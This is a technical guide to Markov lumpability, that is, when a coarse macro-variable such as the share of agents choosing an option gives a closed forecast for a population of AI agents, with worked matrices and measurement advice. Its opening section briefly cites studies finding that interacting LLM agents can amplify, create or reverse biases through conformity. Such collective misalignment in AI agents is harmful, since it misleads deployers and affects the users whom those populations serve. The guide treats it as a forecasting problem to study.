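# When the aggregate behaviour of many AI agents has its own closed dynamics: a guide to Markov lumpability

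## Populations of agents, Markov chains and what a closed description is

Markov lumpability is a property of some random processes with many states. When a process has it, we can sort the states into groups, and knowing the current group is enough to give fixed probabilities for the next one. Suppose a thousand AI agents work side by side, exchange messages and pick up habits from one another. Today 30 per cent of them use option A (a file format, say, or a rule for ranking requests) and the rest use option B. Lumpability bears on whether today's share is enough to predict what share will use A next week.

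Today's share doesn't show which 300 agents use A, what each agent remembers, or what their shared files and message boards contain. Together, these details make up the population's *micro-state*. Even if each agent consisted of nothing but its current option, 1,000 agents would have 2^1000 possible micro-states, a number with 302 digits. With two options, each added agent doubles the total, and *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) notes this growth for even the simplest models. The share is a *macro-variable*, a quantity that a forecaster computes from the micro-state and tracks in its place. It has only 1,001 possible values. A macro-variable is *closed* if its present value determines the probabilities of its next value, whatever the underlying micro-state. The deployer's second question is therefore whether the share is closed.

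Deployers want population-level forecasts because many of the outcomes they care about are properties of the population. For example, Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, note that when agents share posts on people's behalf, whether a post spreads depends on their collective dynamics. Testing agents in isolation does not provide such forecasts. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between agents built on large language models can amplify a bias that the single agent has, create one where it has none, or reverse it. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) starts from the premise that safe agents do not guarantee a safe population, and *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) adds that a safety test on a small population does not establish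 that a larger one is safe. Single-agent measurements can still be useful. Baumann and Starnini could predict the spread of posts from them, provided they measured each agent's response in the local setting in which it would act.

### Chains, blocks and closure

A *Markov chain* is a process that moves between states in steps, where the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* uses the example of a frog jumping between lily pads. The probabilities for its next jump depend on the pad it is on, not on how it got there. A *transition matrix* lists these probabilities, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state, so every row adds up to 1.

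Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, take a small example from an older textbook, the weather in the Land of Oz:

| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose that someone cares only whether the day is nice or bad, and counts both rain and snow as bad. This sorts the three states into two *blocks*, {sun} and {rain, snow}. A block is the set of all states that share one value of the macro-variable, and the blocks together form a *partition*: every state is in exactly one of them. Now look down the first column. Rain gives way to sun with probability 1/4, and so does snow. A person who knows that today is bad gains nothing, for the purpose of guessing whether tomorrow is nice, by asking which kind of bad it is. The macro-variable is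 closed, and it has a two-by-two matrix of its own:

| Today | Nice tomorrow | Bad tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 | 1 |
| Bad | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A traveller who worries only about snow would instead group sun and rain together as "no snow". This grouping does not give a closed description, because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 and rain with probability 1/4. Knowing only that there is no snow today therefore does not determine the probability of snow tomorrow.

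The failure also makes the past matter. On the first snowless day after snow, sun and rain are equally likely, and the chance of snow on the following day is 3/8. If that day turns out snowless too, the chance of snow on the day after it falls to 3/10, because the sun never shines two days running in Oz, which makes rain much more likely than sun on the second snowless day. The chance of snow therefore depends on earlier entries in the traveller's record, even though each day's actual weather depends only on the weather the day before. A forecaster who treated "no snow" as a state with fixed odds would be wrong by an amount that depends on how many days have passed since the last snow.

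If a macro-variable is closed, its present value is enough to predict the probabilities of its future values. Those future values can still be random. In Oz, for example, when today's weather is bad, tomorrow's could be good or bad.

### Where the idea came from

Kemeny and Snell (1976), in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, first published in 1960, gave the condition under which a partition yields a closed description. They required the grouped process to be a Markov chain from every starting distribution, and proved that this happens exactly when all the states in a block have the same total probability of moving into each of the other blocks. This is now called *strong lumpability*. A weaker version requires the Markov property from only some starting distributions. The definition has hardly changed since. Tian and Kannan (2006), in *Lumpability and Commutativity of Markov Processes*,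 quote it before extending it to continuous time, and Chakraborty (2026), in the physics lecture notes *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, states the theorem in much the same form.

Lumpability was applied to populations of agents half a century later. An *agent-based model* is a computer simulation in which many individual actors follow simple rules, used to study what they produce together, such as segregated neighbourhoods or a shared opinion. In 2009, Izquierdo and co-workers showed that ten well-known models of this kind are Markov chains, but the chains were so large that the researchers mostly had to estimate the probabilities numerically. In *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains*, Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2011) wrote down the chain over all configurations of the agents and grouped the configurations by an observable property, such as the number of agents holding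 an opinion. They then used Kemeny and Snell's condition to establish when the grouped process is still a Markov chain.

Modellers had long replaced a population by its totals for convenience, and the 2011 paper made it possible to say when this was justified. Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2012) briefly summarise the programme in *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models*. They explain that grouping introduces memory where the condition fails, and warn that this memory can be infinitely long. *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* (2014) continued the work and kept the condition at its centre. The agents in all these papers are simulated people who follow very simple rules. Whether agents that run on trained models meet the same condition has to be tested empirically.

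### Three kinds of forecast

A *transient forecast* is a forecast for a stated time after a known start, or of the time until some event. The deployer who asks about next week wants one. A *stationary distribution* is a distribution over states that does not change as the chain runs; when there is only one, it gives the long-run share of time that the chain spends in each state. An *eventual outcome* is the state where a chain that can get stuck ends up, such as consensus on one option. Stationary distributions and eventual outcomes correspond to a division that Kemeny and Snell make in their preface between ergodic chains, which keep moving among all their states, and absorbing chains, which end in a state they cannot leave.

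Two toy populations show how much the three can differ, even though a macro-variable is closed in both. The first is the copying model of Banisch and colleagues. Each step draws two agents at random, and the first adopts the second's option. With 300 users of A among 1,000 agents, the number of users rises by one if the first agent uses B (probability 0.7) and the second uses A (probability 0.3), which gives 0.21. The probability of a fall is the same. The second population comes from an urn model that Chakraborty works through, with agents as the balls and options as the urns. Each step draws one agent at random, and that agent switches to the other option. It doesn't matter in either model which 300 agents use A.

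| Starting from 300 users of A | Copying model | Switching model |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | up one: 0.21; down one: 0.21; no change: 0.58 | up one: 0.70; down one: 0.30 |
| After 10,000 steps | mean 300, standard deviation about 64 | mean 500, standard deviation about 16 |
| Stationary distribution | not unique: each consensus, once reached, lasts | binomial, centred on 500 |
| Eventual outcome | all on A: 0.3; all on B: 0.7 | none, the population never stops |

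If a week contains 10,000 steps, the deployer of the copying agents can expect 30 per cent next week, give or take about six points. The deployer of the switching agents, starting from the same 30 per cent, should expect about 50 per cent. Closure guarantees that today's share is all the forecaster needs to know about the population's current state, but the forecaster must still learn the rule for how the share changes.

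The copying model is certain to end in consensus, and the odds of each consensus can be calculated directly from today's share. But the formula of Banisch and colleagues gives a mean time to consensus of about 610,000 steps from this start, more than a year at the same pace, so knowing how the model ends can be of little help in predicting what happens before then. Banisch and colleagues regard this transient stage as the most important in practice, partly because the end of such a chain is trivial and partly because something from outside is likely to disturb the population before it gets there.

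A closed macro-variable can leave out nearly all the information about individual agents. In the long run of the switching model, it takes 1,000 bits to specify which agent uses which option. The number of users contains only about six bits, by the approximation in Chakraborty, and those six are enough to forecast the number of users.

### Closure belongs to a population and a macro-variable together

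In Oz, one way of grouping the weather was closed and another was not. The same goes for agents: it makes no sense to call a population closed until someone has said which macro-variable they mean to watch. Chakraborty gives a four-state matrix, built to make a point about reversibility, that one can read as a population of two agents. Each state lists the first agent's option and then the second's:

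| Now | A, A next | A, B next | B, A next | B, B next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B, B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first agent's option is a closed macro-variable, because the probability that the first agent changes option is 0.5 in every row of the matrix. The second agent's option is not closed, because the second agent moves from A to B with probability 0.4 when the first uses A, but 0.3 when the first uses B. The two variables differ because only the second agent responds to the other agent's option.

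The number of agents using A, which a deployer would normally watch, is not closed either. When exactly one agent uses A, the probability that both will use it at the next step is 0 if that agent is the first and 0.5 if it is the second. Even with only two agents and four micro-states, a dashboard that displayed "one of two" would omit which agent uses A, and the forecast depends on that.

A macro-variable can also be closed without being worth watching. The first agent's option is closed, but the forecast for it is an even chance whatever its present value. In every population, the complete micro-state is closed but too detailed to handle, and a quantity that never changes, such as the number of agents in a population of fixed size, is closed but uninformative. A useful macro-variable is coarse enough to handle and still informative about something the deployer cares about.

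In the copying model, the number of users is closed because each agent is equally likely to meet any other. Atay and colleagues consider a version in which the agents form two communities and meet mostly within their own, and there the number of users is no longer closed. A deployer who changed only which agents talk to each other could therefore find that a dashboard showing the number of users is no longer enough to predict how that number will change.

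## Writing the population down as a Markov chain

To test whether a share is closed, a forecaster has to compare micro-states, and must first write down what a micro-state contains and how one leads to the next. In *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) call the choice of state variables the crucial step in turning a simulation into a Markov chain. With the right choice, the transition probabilities are the same at step 5 and at step 5,000.

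The state includes everything that affects the next step and can change during the run, while influences that stay fixed go into the transition probabilities. Izquierdo and colleagues use a running example in which simulated walkers on a grid look for warm patches and houses. The temperatures and houses affect the walkers' moves but never change, so the state needs only the walkers' positions.

### The agent's state and its memory

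An AI agent's state could include its current option, its memory, its prompt and the version of the model it runs on. The prompt and the model version usually stay fixed, so they add no states, even if they differ from agent to agent. But if an agent can rewrite its own prompt, the prompt has to be part of the state.

The smallest useful state for an agent is just its current option. At each step, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) picks one agent at random, shows it the opinions of all the others and asks which of two opinions it supports. If only an agent's opinion carries over from earlier queries, each agent has two states.

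The agents in Flint and colleagues' study need more states. They play a naming game in which two agents meet, each proposes one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. Each agent's prompt lists its latest meetings, up to five. Each meeting has four possible records, since the agent and its partner each chose one of two words. The prompt also includes scores, but these follow from the words and add no states. An agent that remembers no meetings has one possible memory, an agent that remembers one meeting has four, and so on up to 4^5 = 1,024 for five meetings, which makes 1,365 possible memories in total.

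Such a process becomes Markov when the state includes each agent's memory. Suppose an agent adopts whichever option it saw in most of its last three meetings. Two agents may both use A today, one having seen A, A, A and the other A, A, B, in that order. If both now see B, the first stays with A and the second switches, so the state has to record the ordered triple rather than just the current option. At each meeting the oldest entry drops out, the other two move along, and a new entry is added. Only the new entry is random, and its probability depends on what the rest of the population is doing now. The same construction works for any finite memory. An agent that remembers its last m observations, each with c possible values, needs c^m states. A memory that grows without limit needs infinitely many states, unless the agent can only read a bounded part of it.

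The price is the number of joint states. If each of N agents has S states, the population has S^N.

| Contents of an agent's state | States per agent | Joint states of 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Current option | 2 | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Last three options seen | 8 | about 2 × 10^90 |
| Up to five meetings in the naming game | 1,365 | about 3 × 10^313 |

A computer that listed a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through the first row.

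If the chain has few enough states, we can forecast it by writing the starting probabilities as a row vector and multiplying by the transition matrix once per step. Izquierdo and colleagues did this for a single walker on a grid of 33 by 33 patches, which has 1,089 states. A chain for 100 walkers would have 1,089^100 states, too many to compute with, but they still got exact results because the walkers ignore one another and the single-walker chain applies to each of them. This doesn't work when agents influence each other.

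The forecaster's own definitions can require memory too. Flint and colleagues count a population as converged once at least 98 per cent of the last 3N interactions have succeeded. With 24 agents, that is the last 72 interactions, and the agents' five-meeting memories do not always reach back that far. To forecast the time of convergence under this definition, the chain's state must also include the recent outcomes.

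Shared files and message boards go into the micro-state in the same way. In models where agents move around a lattice, Banisch and colleagues treat each site as an extra "agent" whose attribute records whether anyone occupies it. A board that displays the last ten posts, each for A or for B, is an extra agent with up to 1,024 states, and it multiplies the number of joint states by that factor.

### Meetings, update order and chance

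What remains is the rule that takes one micro-state to the next. *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* splits each step into a random draw and a fixed rule that the draw selects. Take three agents in the copying model, with options A, B, B. The first agent drawn copies the second, and there are six equally likely pairs:

| Pairs drawn | Next micro-state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
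| (1,2), (1,3) | B, B, B | 2/6 |
| (2,3), (3,2) | A, B, B (no change) | 2/6 |
| (2,1) | A, A, B | 1/6 |
| (3,1) | A, B, A | 1/6 |

This is one row of the transition matrix, and the other seven follow the same way. If the draws are independent and come from the same distribution at every step, the result is a Markov chain. For agents built on language models, the draw must also include the random sampling of the answer.

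The pairs need not be equally likely. If agents in one team meet more often, the transition probabilities change but the process is still a Markov chain. If agents choose partners based on past meetings, however, the network of contacts changes during the run and has to be part of the state. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, so recording only whether each pair is in contact multiplies the number of joint states by 2^4950.

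The order in which agents update can change the outcome, even when each agent follows the same rule. Suppose one agent holds option A, another holds option B, and each copies the other when it updates. If they update one at a time, they agree after one step. If they update together, they swap options at every step and never agree. The update order also affects how many micro-states can follow the current one. With 100 agents and two options, at most 101 micro-states can follow if one agent updates at a time, but all 2^100 may be possible if all the agents update together.

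Real deployments often fall between these cases. If agents take turns in a fixed order, the state must include whose turn it is. If an agent reads a message board and posts its answer a minute later, other agents may have posted in between, so the state must also include what the agent read.

### A language model is already a Markov chain

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it uses the text in its *context window*, the limited stretch it can take into account, to compute a probability for every possible next token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the whole window determines these probabilities, not the last token alone. The window works like the earlier three-meeting memory, but holds much more.

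Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens is a Markov chain with roughly T^K states, one for each possible context. A context shorter than the window grows by one token at each step and never recurs. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, which it approaches from any prompt, provided every token always has some probability of being chosen. If the model always takes the most likely token, the text must end in a repeating cycle, as Pakniyat (2026) proves in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, and different prompts can lead to different cycles.

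None of this gives a deployer a usable forecast, first because the chain is too large. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transition probabilities for GPT-3, a model from 2020, at about 10^9632, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. Context windows have grown since, and Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow's *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) gives a window on the order of a million tokens and a vocabulary of about 100,000, which makes 10^5,000,000 possible contexts. Most of these are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) proposes counting only the continuations that language allows. But with just ten plausible continuations per token, GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would still have more than 10^2000 contexts.

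Slow convergence is another problem. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 14 states. They varied its *temperature*, the setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its choices. At a temperature of 1, the model took 300 steps to reach its stationary distribution. At 0.2, it still hadn't reached it after a million. Their bound for larger models is that after n steps, no transition probability differs from its long-run value by more than (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in K steps. But those probabilities add up to 1 over T^K contexts, so ε cannot exceed 1/T^K. For GPT-3 that is about 10^−9628, which is so small that the bound guarantees nothing within any realistic time. Actual convergence might be much faster, but we can't tell from the bound.

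Deployers write prompts to change what agents do, but the stationary distribution does not depend on the prompt, so even knowing it would not show a prompt's effect. It also describes a model that generates text with no outside input, whereas agents receive messages and tool results. Pakniyat models these inputs as jumps imposed on the context from outside the model. He adds that the chain's probabilities do not measure whether the text is correct, so checking correctness requires a separate evaluator.

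Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, used a coarser state, the whole sentence. A model rewrote a sentence, then repeatedly rewrote its own output. Its only input at each step was a fixed prompt and the latest version, so the process is Markov by construction. They ran it for 500 steps with GPT-4o mini from 450 starting sentences, and in the last 50 steps about 70 per cent of the runs were still producing sentences that had not appeared before. They then fitted a chain to the first half of each run, with all the rarer sentences merged into one state. The chain's stationary distribution predicted the second half slightly worse than the sentence frequencies from the first half did. The merging may partly explain this, since nobody had established that the merged description was closed.

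The state can be much smaller when the software around the model rebuilds the prompt for every query. In Flint and colleagues' naming game, each query starts afresh from the agent's record of up to five meetings, so 1,365 states describe the agent exactly, however many contexts the underlying model could distinguish. For an agent that keeps its whole conversation, any short summary of the state is an approximation.

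### Measuring the response function

Once the agent's states are listed, the chain needs transition probabilities. These come from the agent's *response function*, which is the probability of each action given what the agent is shown and what it remembers. To measure it, an experimenter fixes the prompt, the model version and the temperature, and varies only the information the agent receives. For example, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measures how the probability of supporting an option varies with the average opinion of the group.

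One method is to repeat the query and count the answers. If the true probability is p, the standard error of an estimate from n independent queries is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 200 this is about 0.035, so a measured 0.50 is compatible with anything from about 0.43 to 0.57. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,500 queries. These numbers are for one situation, and covering all 1,365 memories of the naming game at 200 queries each would take 273,000 queries. Izquierdo and colleagues recommend a simple check for simulation runs that also works here, which is to split the sample into two halves and see whether they agree.

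Sampling can miss rare answers. If an agent surrounded by users of A answers A in all 200 queries, its probability of answering B could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A probability that small hardly affects a forecast of the next few steps, but whether it is exactly zero decides the eventual outcome, because consensus on A is final only if the population has no chance of leaving it.

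The other method is to read the probabilities directly from the model. Flint and colleagues did this for every memory state, rescaled the probabilities of the two permitted words to add up to 1, and stored the results. Simulations using these stored values agreed closely with runs that queried the model. Reading the probabilities directly removes the sampling error, but the answer must appear at a known place in the output. Flint and colleagues had the model answer first and give its reasons afterwards. If a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities at the answer depend on the reasoning it happened to write, and the experimenter again has to estimate them by repeating the query. Also, not all providers make the probabilities available.

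The result holds for the prompt wording used. Models can favour whichever option comes first, so Flint and colleagues randomised the order of the two words. If a deployed prompt always lists A first, the measurement should too.

### What breaks the description

A list of states can look complete and still omit an input that affects the next step, such as the load on the provider's server. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*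 (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the main cause of such differences in another serving system.

If the load varies independently from one step to the next, it is one more random draw and the process is still a Markov chain. If the load stays high for hours, or rises because the agents are busy, it connects one step to later ones. The forecaster can then record the load as part of the state or remove its influence. Thinking Machines removed it by rewriting the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the output, after which all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. For other inputs, such as messages from human users, recording them is often the only option, and the forecast then needs a model of how they arrive.

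Tools with hidden state can also break the Markov property. A search tool may return different results as its index changes, and a service that allows 100 calls an hour behaves differently on call 101. If the hidden quantity is simple, like the number of calls made so far, the experimenter can include it in the micro-state as part of the environment. Otherwise, the experimenter can reset the tool before each call or substitute a frozen copy. Both restore the Markov property, but the tools then differ from those in the live deployment, so the forecast applies there only if the difference is small.

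The provider may also update the model during the run, which changes the transition probabilities and makes the measured response function out of date. Fixing the version prevents this. Where that is impossible, the forecaster has to measure the response function again and start a new chain from the micro-state at the time of the switch. Changes that follow a known schedule are easier to handle. When Geng and colleagues alternated between prompts, the transition probabilities depended on the step number, and they note that adding the active prompt to the state makes the probabilities constant. The same works for a planned rotation of model versions. If an update is unannounced, a transient forecast that ends before it still holds, but a stationary distribution or eventual outcome calculated from the old version can no longer be relied on.

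## Testing whether a chosen macro-variable is exactly closed

With the transition probabilities in hand, a forecaster can test a macro-variable by adding and comparing. For a micro-state x and a block D, let p(x, D) be the total probability that the next micro-state lies in D, which is the sum of the transition probabilities from x to every micro-state in D. In these terms, the condition that Kemeny and Snell gave for strong lumpability is that, for every pair of blocks C and D,

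p(x, D) = p(y, D) for all micro-states x and y in C.

The common value is then the probability that the macro-variable moves from C to D.

This condition is both necessary and sufficient. To prove that it is necessary, suppose the grouped process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities from every starting distribution. If the population starts in state x of group C, the probability of moving from C to D is p(x, D). If it starts in another state y of C, the probability is p(y, D). The two must be equal because the transition probabilities don't depend on the start.

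Now suppose the condition holds, and a forecaster who has watched only the blocks sees that the process is in C. Each micro-state x in C has some probability w(x), which depends on where the process started and which blocks it has visited. The probability that the process moves next to D is the sum of w(x) × p(x, D) over the micro-states in C. Since p(x, D) is the same for all of them and the weights w(x) add up to 1, the sum equals that shared value whatever the weights are. The past affects only the weights, so it has no effect on the forecast.

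A single pair of micro-states that violates the condition shows that a macro-variable is not closed. To prove that it is closed, the forecaster has to show that the condition holds for every micro-state in every block. The forecaster can do this by hand for three agents, but a thousand agents require a general argument, usually from symmetry.

### Three agents who copy one another

This example uses the three copying agents again, with the number that use A as the macro-variable. Each draw now selects an ordered pair of agents that are connected to each other, and all such pairs are equally likely.

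If all three agents are connected, the six pairs listed earlier for A, B, B apply. Whichever agent is the lone user of A, it switches to B with probability 1/3, and one of the others switches to A with probability 1/3. When two agents use A, the same probabilities apply with A and B swapped, and a population in consensus never changes. The number of agents using A is therefore closed. If agents could also draw themselves, as *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* allows in one version, each 1/3 would become 2/9, whichever agent is the lone user.

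Cutting the link between agents 2 and 3 leaves four ordered pairs, each with probability 1/4, and agent 1 is in all of them. The table leaves out the two consensus states, which never change.

| Micro-state (agents 1, 2, 3) | Users of A now | 0 next | 1 next | 2 next | 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, B | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B, A, B | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B, B, A | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
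| B, A, A | 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A, B, A | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A, A, B | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The first three rows belong to one block but differ. A lone user of A joins the others with probability 1/2 if it is agent 1 and 1/4 if it is agent 2 or 3, so the number of users is no longer closed. *Markov Chain Aggregation* states the general rule that, for copying agents whose links work equally in both directions, the number of users is closed only if every pair is equally likely to meet.

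The table also suggests a repair. The rows for agents 2 and 3 agree with each other, and only agent 1 is different, so the forecaster can record agent 1's option separately and count the users of A among the other two. This gives six blocks in place of eight micro-states:

| Agent 1's option, users of A among agents 2 and 3 | Next |
|---|---|
| A, 0 | (B, 0) with probability 1/2; (A, 1) with probability 1/2 |
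| A, 1 | (B, 1) with probability 1/4; (A, 2) with probability 1/4; otherwise no change |
| A, 2 | no change |
| B, 0 | no change |
| B, 1 | (A, 1) with probability 1/4; (B, 0) with probability 1/4; otherwise no change |
| B, 2 | (A, 2) with probability 1/2; (B, 1) with probability 1/2 |

Only the blocks (A, 1) and (B, 1) contain more than one micro-state. In each, the two micro-states differ only in whether agent 2 or agent 3 uses A, and both have the probabilities shown, so the condition holds. Here the method only reduces eight micro-states to six blocks, but if 999 agents are each connected only to one central agent, it reduces 2^1000 micro-states to 2,000 blocks.

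### The condition as a matrix equation

Let P be the transition matrix over micro-states. Let V be a matrix with one row per micro-state and one column per block, with a 1 where the micro-state belongs to the block and a 0 elsewhere. The product PV contains the totals p(x, D), with one row per micro-state x and one column per block D. The table for the cut network consists of rows of PV. The condition is that micro-states in the same block have identical rows in PV.

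To get from PV to a matrix with one row per block, choose *within-block weights*, which are assumed probabilities for the micro-states inside each block. Put them in a matrix U with one row per block. The product UPV averages the rows of PV within each block, and when the chain is strongly lumpable this gives the transition matrix of the macro-variable. Since the rows being averaged are identical, any weights will do. Kemeny and Snell write the condition itself as

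VUPV = PV,

which means that replacing each row of PV by its block's average changes nothing.

We cannot tell from UPV alone whether the condition holds, because UPV is a valid transition matrix for any choice of weights. Suppose we give the three possible lone users of A in the cut network equal weights. The average probability that the lone user joins the others is then (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/3, the same as in the fully connected network, and the other entries match too. An experimenter who started many runs with a randomly chosen lone user and averaged the results of the first step could not tell the two networks apart. To see the difference, they would have to group the runs by which agent started as the lone user.

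Testing a single step is enough. If the equation holds, the two-step matrix of the macro-variable is UPVUPV = UP(PV) = UP²V, which is the same as running the full chain for two steps and then grouping. The same is true for any number of steps, so a macro-variable that passes gives correct transient forecasts at every horizon. Kemeny and Snell also show that, in a chain with final states, which it cannot leave, the mean time to reach one is the same from every micro-state in a block, provided no block mixes final states with others. A closed macro-variable that meets this condition is therefore enough to forecast the mean time to consensus.

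A closed macro-variable can stop being closed if the forecaster simplifies it further. Kemeny and Snell consider a walker on five positions in a row who stops at either end, and they group the positions by distance from the middle. The grouping is lumpable if steps to the left and right are equally likely, but not otherwise. Apart from the steps on which nothing changes, the number of A users among four fully connected copying agents follows the walk with equally likely steps. Distance from the middle corresponds to the size of the minority, so the size of the minority is closed too. If the agents were biased towards A, the number of A users could still be closed, but the size of the minority would not be, because a lone user of A would be more likely to gain a follower than a lone user of B.

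### Macro-variables that are Markov only from some starts

In the cut network, the two problematic micro-states are those in which agent 1 disagrees with both other agents. The population can reach these states only by starting in them. To isolate agent 1, an agent that agrees with it would have to switch to the third agent's choice, but those two are not connected. From any other start, the number of users rises with probability 1/4 and falls with probability 1/4 until consensus. The number of users is therefore a Markov chain from those starts, although it is not closed.

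This is *weak lumpability*, in which the macro-variable is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution over micro-states, but not necessarily all. The forecasts are then correct only if the population starts from such a distribution and nobody interferes afterwards. Suppose agents 1 and 2 use B, agent 3 uses A, and an operator swaps the choices of agents 1 and 3. There is still one user of A, but the probability that the A user joins the others at the next step has risen from 1/4 to 1/2.

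Weak lumpability can also arise when the process keeps returning to every micro-state. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) gives a three-state matrix that one can read as a single agent with a hidden attitude. When the agent uses option B, it is either committed or wavering, but an observer sees only which option it uses.

| Now | A next | B, committed next | B, wavering next |
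|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B, committed | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, wavering | 4/9 | 1/18 | 1/2 |

A committed agent never returns to A at the next step, while a wavering one returns with probability 4/9, so the option is not closed. But suppose that an agent using B is committed with probability 1/4 and wavering with probability 3/4. It returns to A with probability 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3. The probability that it stays with B and is then committed is 1/6, and the probability that it stays and is then wavering is 1/2, so the ratio of committed to wavering is still 1 to 3. Agents arriving from A have the same ratio. The ratio therefore stays the same over time, and the observer can use 1/3 at every step.

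If an agent starts out committed and is still using B, its chance of returning to A is 0 at the first step, 2/9 at the second and 2/7 at the third, approaching 1/3 from below. After its first visit to A, the observer's figure of 1/3 is exactly right. Starting in the committed state therefore makes the observer's transient forecasts wrong, but the long-run share of time that the agent spends using A is still 1/4.

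If a chain can get from every state to every other, weak lumpability can be tested from the stationary distribution alone, without trying every possible start. Peng (1996), in *On weak lumpability of a finite Markov chain*, restates Kemeny and Snell's theorem that if the macro-variable is a Markov chain from at least one starting distribution, it is also one from the stationary distribution. So if the macro-variable has memory when the chain starts from its stationary distribution, it has memory from every start, and the chain is not even weakly lumpable.

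The traveller in Oz who watches only for snow is such a case. In the stationary distribution, a fifth of days are sunny, two fifths are rainy and two fifths are snowy. All the weather histories from the earlier example therefore occur. The chance of snow the next day still depends on how many snowless days have passed, so the chain is not even weakly lumpable when sunny and rainy days are grouped as "no snow".

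Peng also shows that self-reproducing weights are necessary as well as sufficient when any two different distributions over micro-states eventually lead to different forecasts for the macro-variable. The agent with the hidden attitude meets this condition, so the observer's chain is correct only from starts with the one-to-three ratio, or from A. The test for such chains is to compute the stationary distribution, take its within-block weights, and check whether one step preserves them.

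This does not settle the question for populations that end in consensus, because their stationary distributions assign probability only to the final states. Rubino and Sericola separately treat chains that get stuck in a final state and chains in continuous time.

### Buchholz's exact lumpability

Strong lumpability compares the rows of the transition matrix, while Buchholz's exact lumpability compares its columns. Exact lumpability requires that, for every block C, the transition probabilities from all the micro-states of C into a single micro-state have the same sum for any two micro-states in the same block. If the micro-states in each block start out equally likely, they stay equally likely, because each receives the same amount of probability as the others in its block.

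A four-state matrix in *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) meets this condition, though the paper uses it for another purpose. The matrix describes an agent that decides one step ahead. At each step, it carries out its plan, then flips a fair coin to choose the next one.

| Option now, plan for next step | A, plan A | A, plan B | B, plan A | B, plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
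| A, plan A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, plan B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, plan A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, plan B | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If we group the micro-states by the option now in use, the first two rows sum to 1/2 in each of the four columns, and so do the last two, so the column condition holds. The row condition fails because the plan determines the next option with certainty. If the first plan is also a coin flip, an observer who sees only the options sees a sequence of independent coin flips and can't forecast better from that record than "A with probability 1/2".

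Suppose an operator has set the plans of a thousand such agents to A. The observer would forecast about 500 users of A at the next step, give or take 16, but all 1,000 agents would use A. One step later, the forecast would be correct again.

Buchholz's condition lets the forecaster work back from block probabilities to individual micro-states, which strong lumpability does not guarantee. If a block of ten micro-states has probability 0.4 at some future step, each of them has probability 0.04, provided that the starting probability was spread evenly within each block. Michel and Siegle discuss a strongly lumpable chain where this kind of recovery fails. It has states 1, 2 and 3, with states 1 and 2 forming a block. Straight after state 3, the chain is twice as likely to be in state 1 as in state 2, but in the long run state 2 is slightly more likely, by eight to seven. Forecasts for the block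 are correct throughout, but no fixed weights describe how its probability is split between states 1 and 2.

| Condition | Starts from which forecasts for the macro-variable are correct | Probabilities of single micro-states |
|---|---|---|
| Strong lumpability | every start | need the full chain in general |
| Buchholz's exact lumpability | at least those that are even within each block | equal shares of the block, from those starts |
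| Weak lumpability | at least one start, but possibly few | need the full chain in general |

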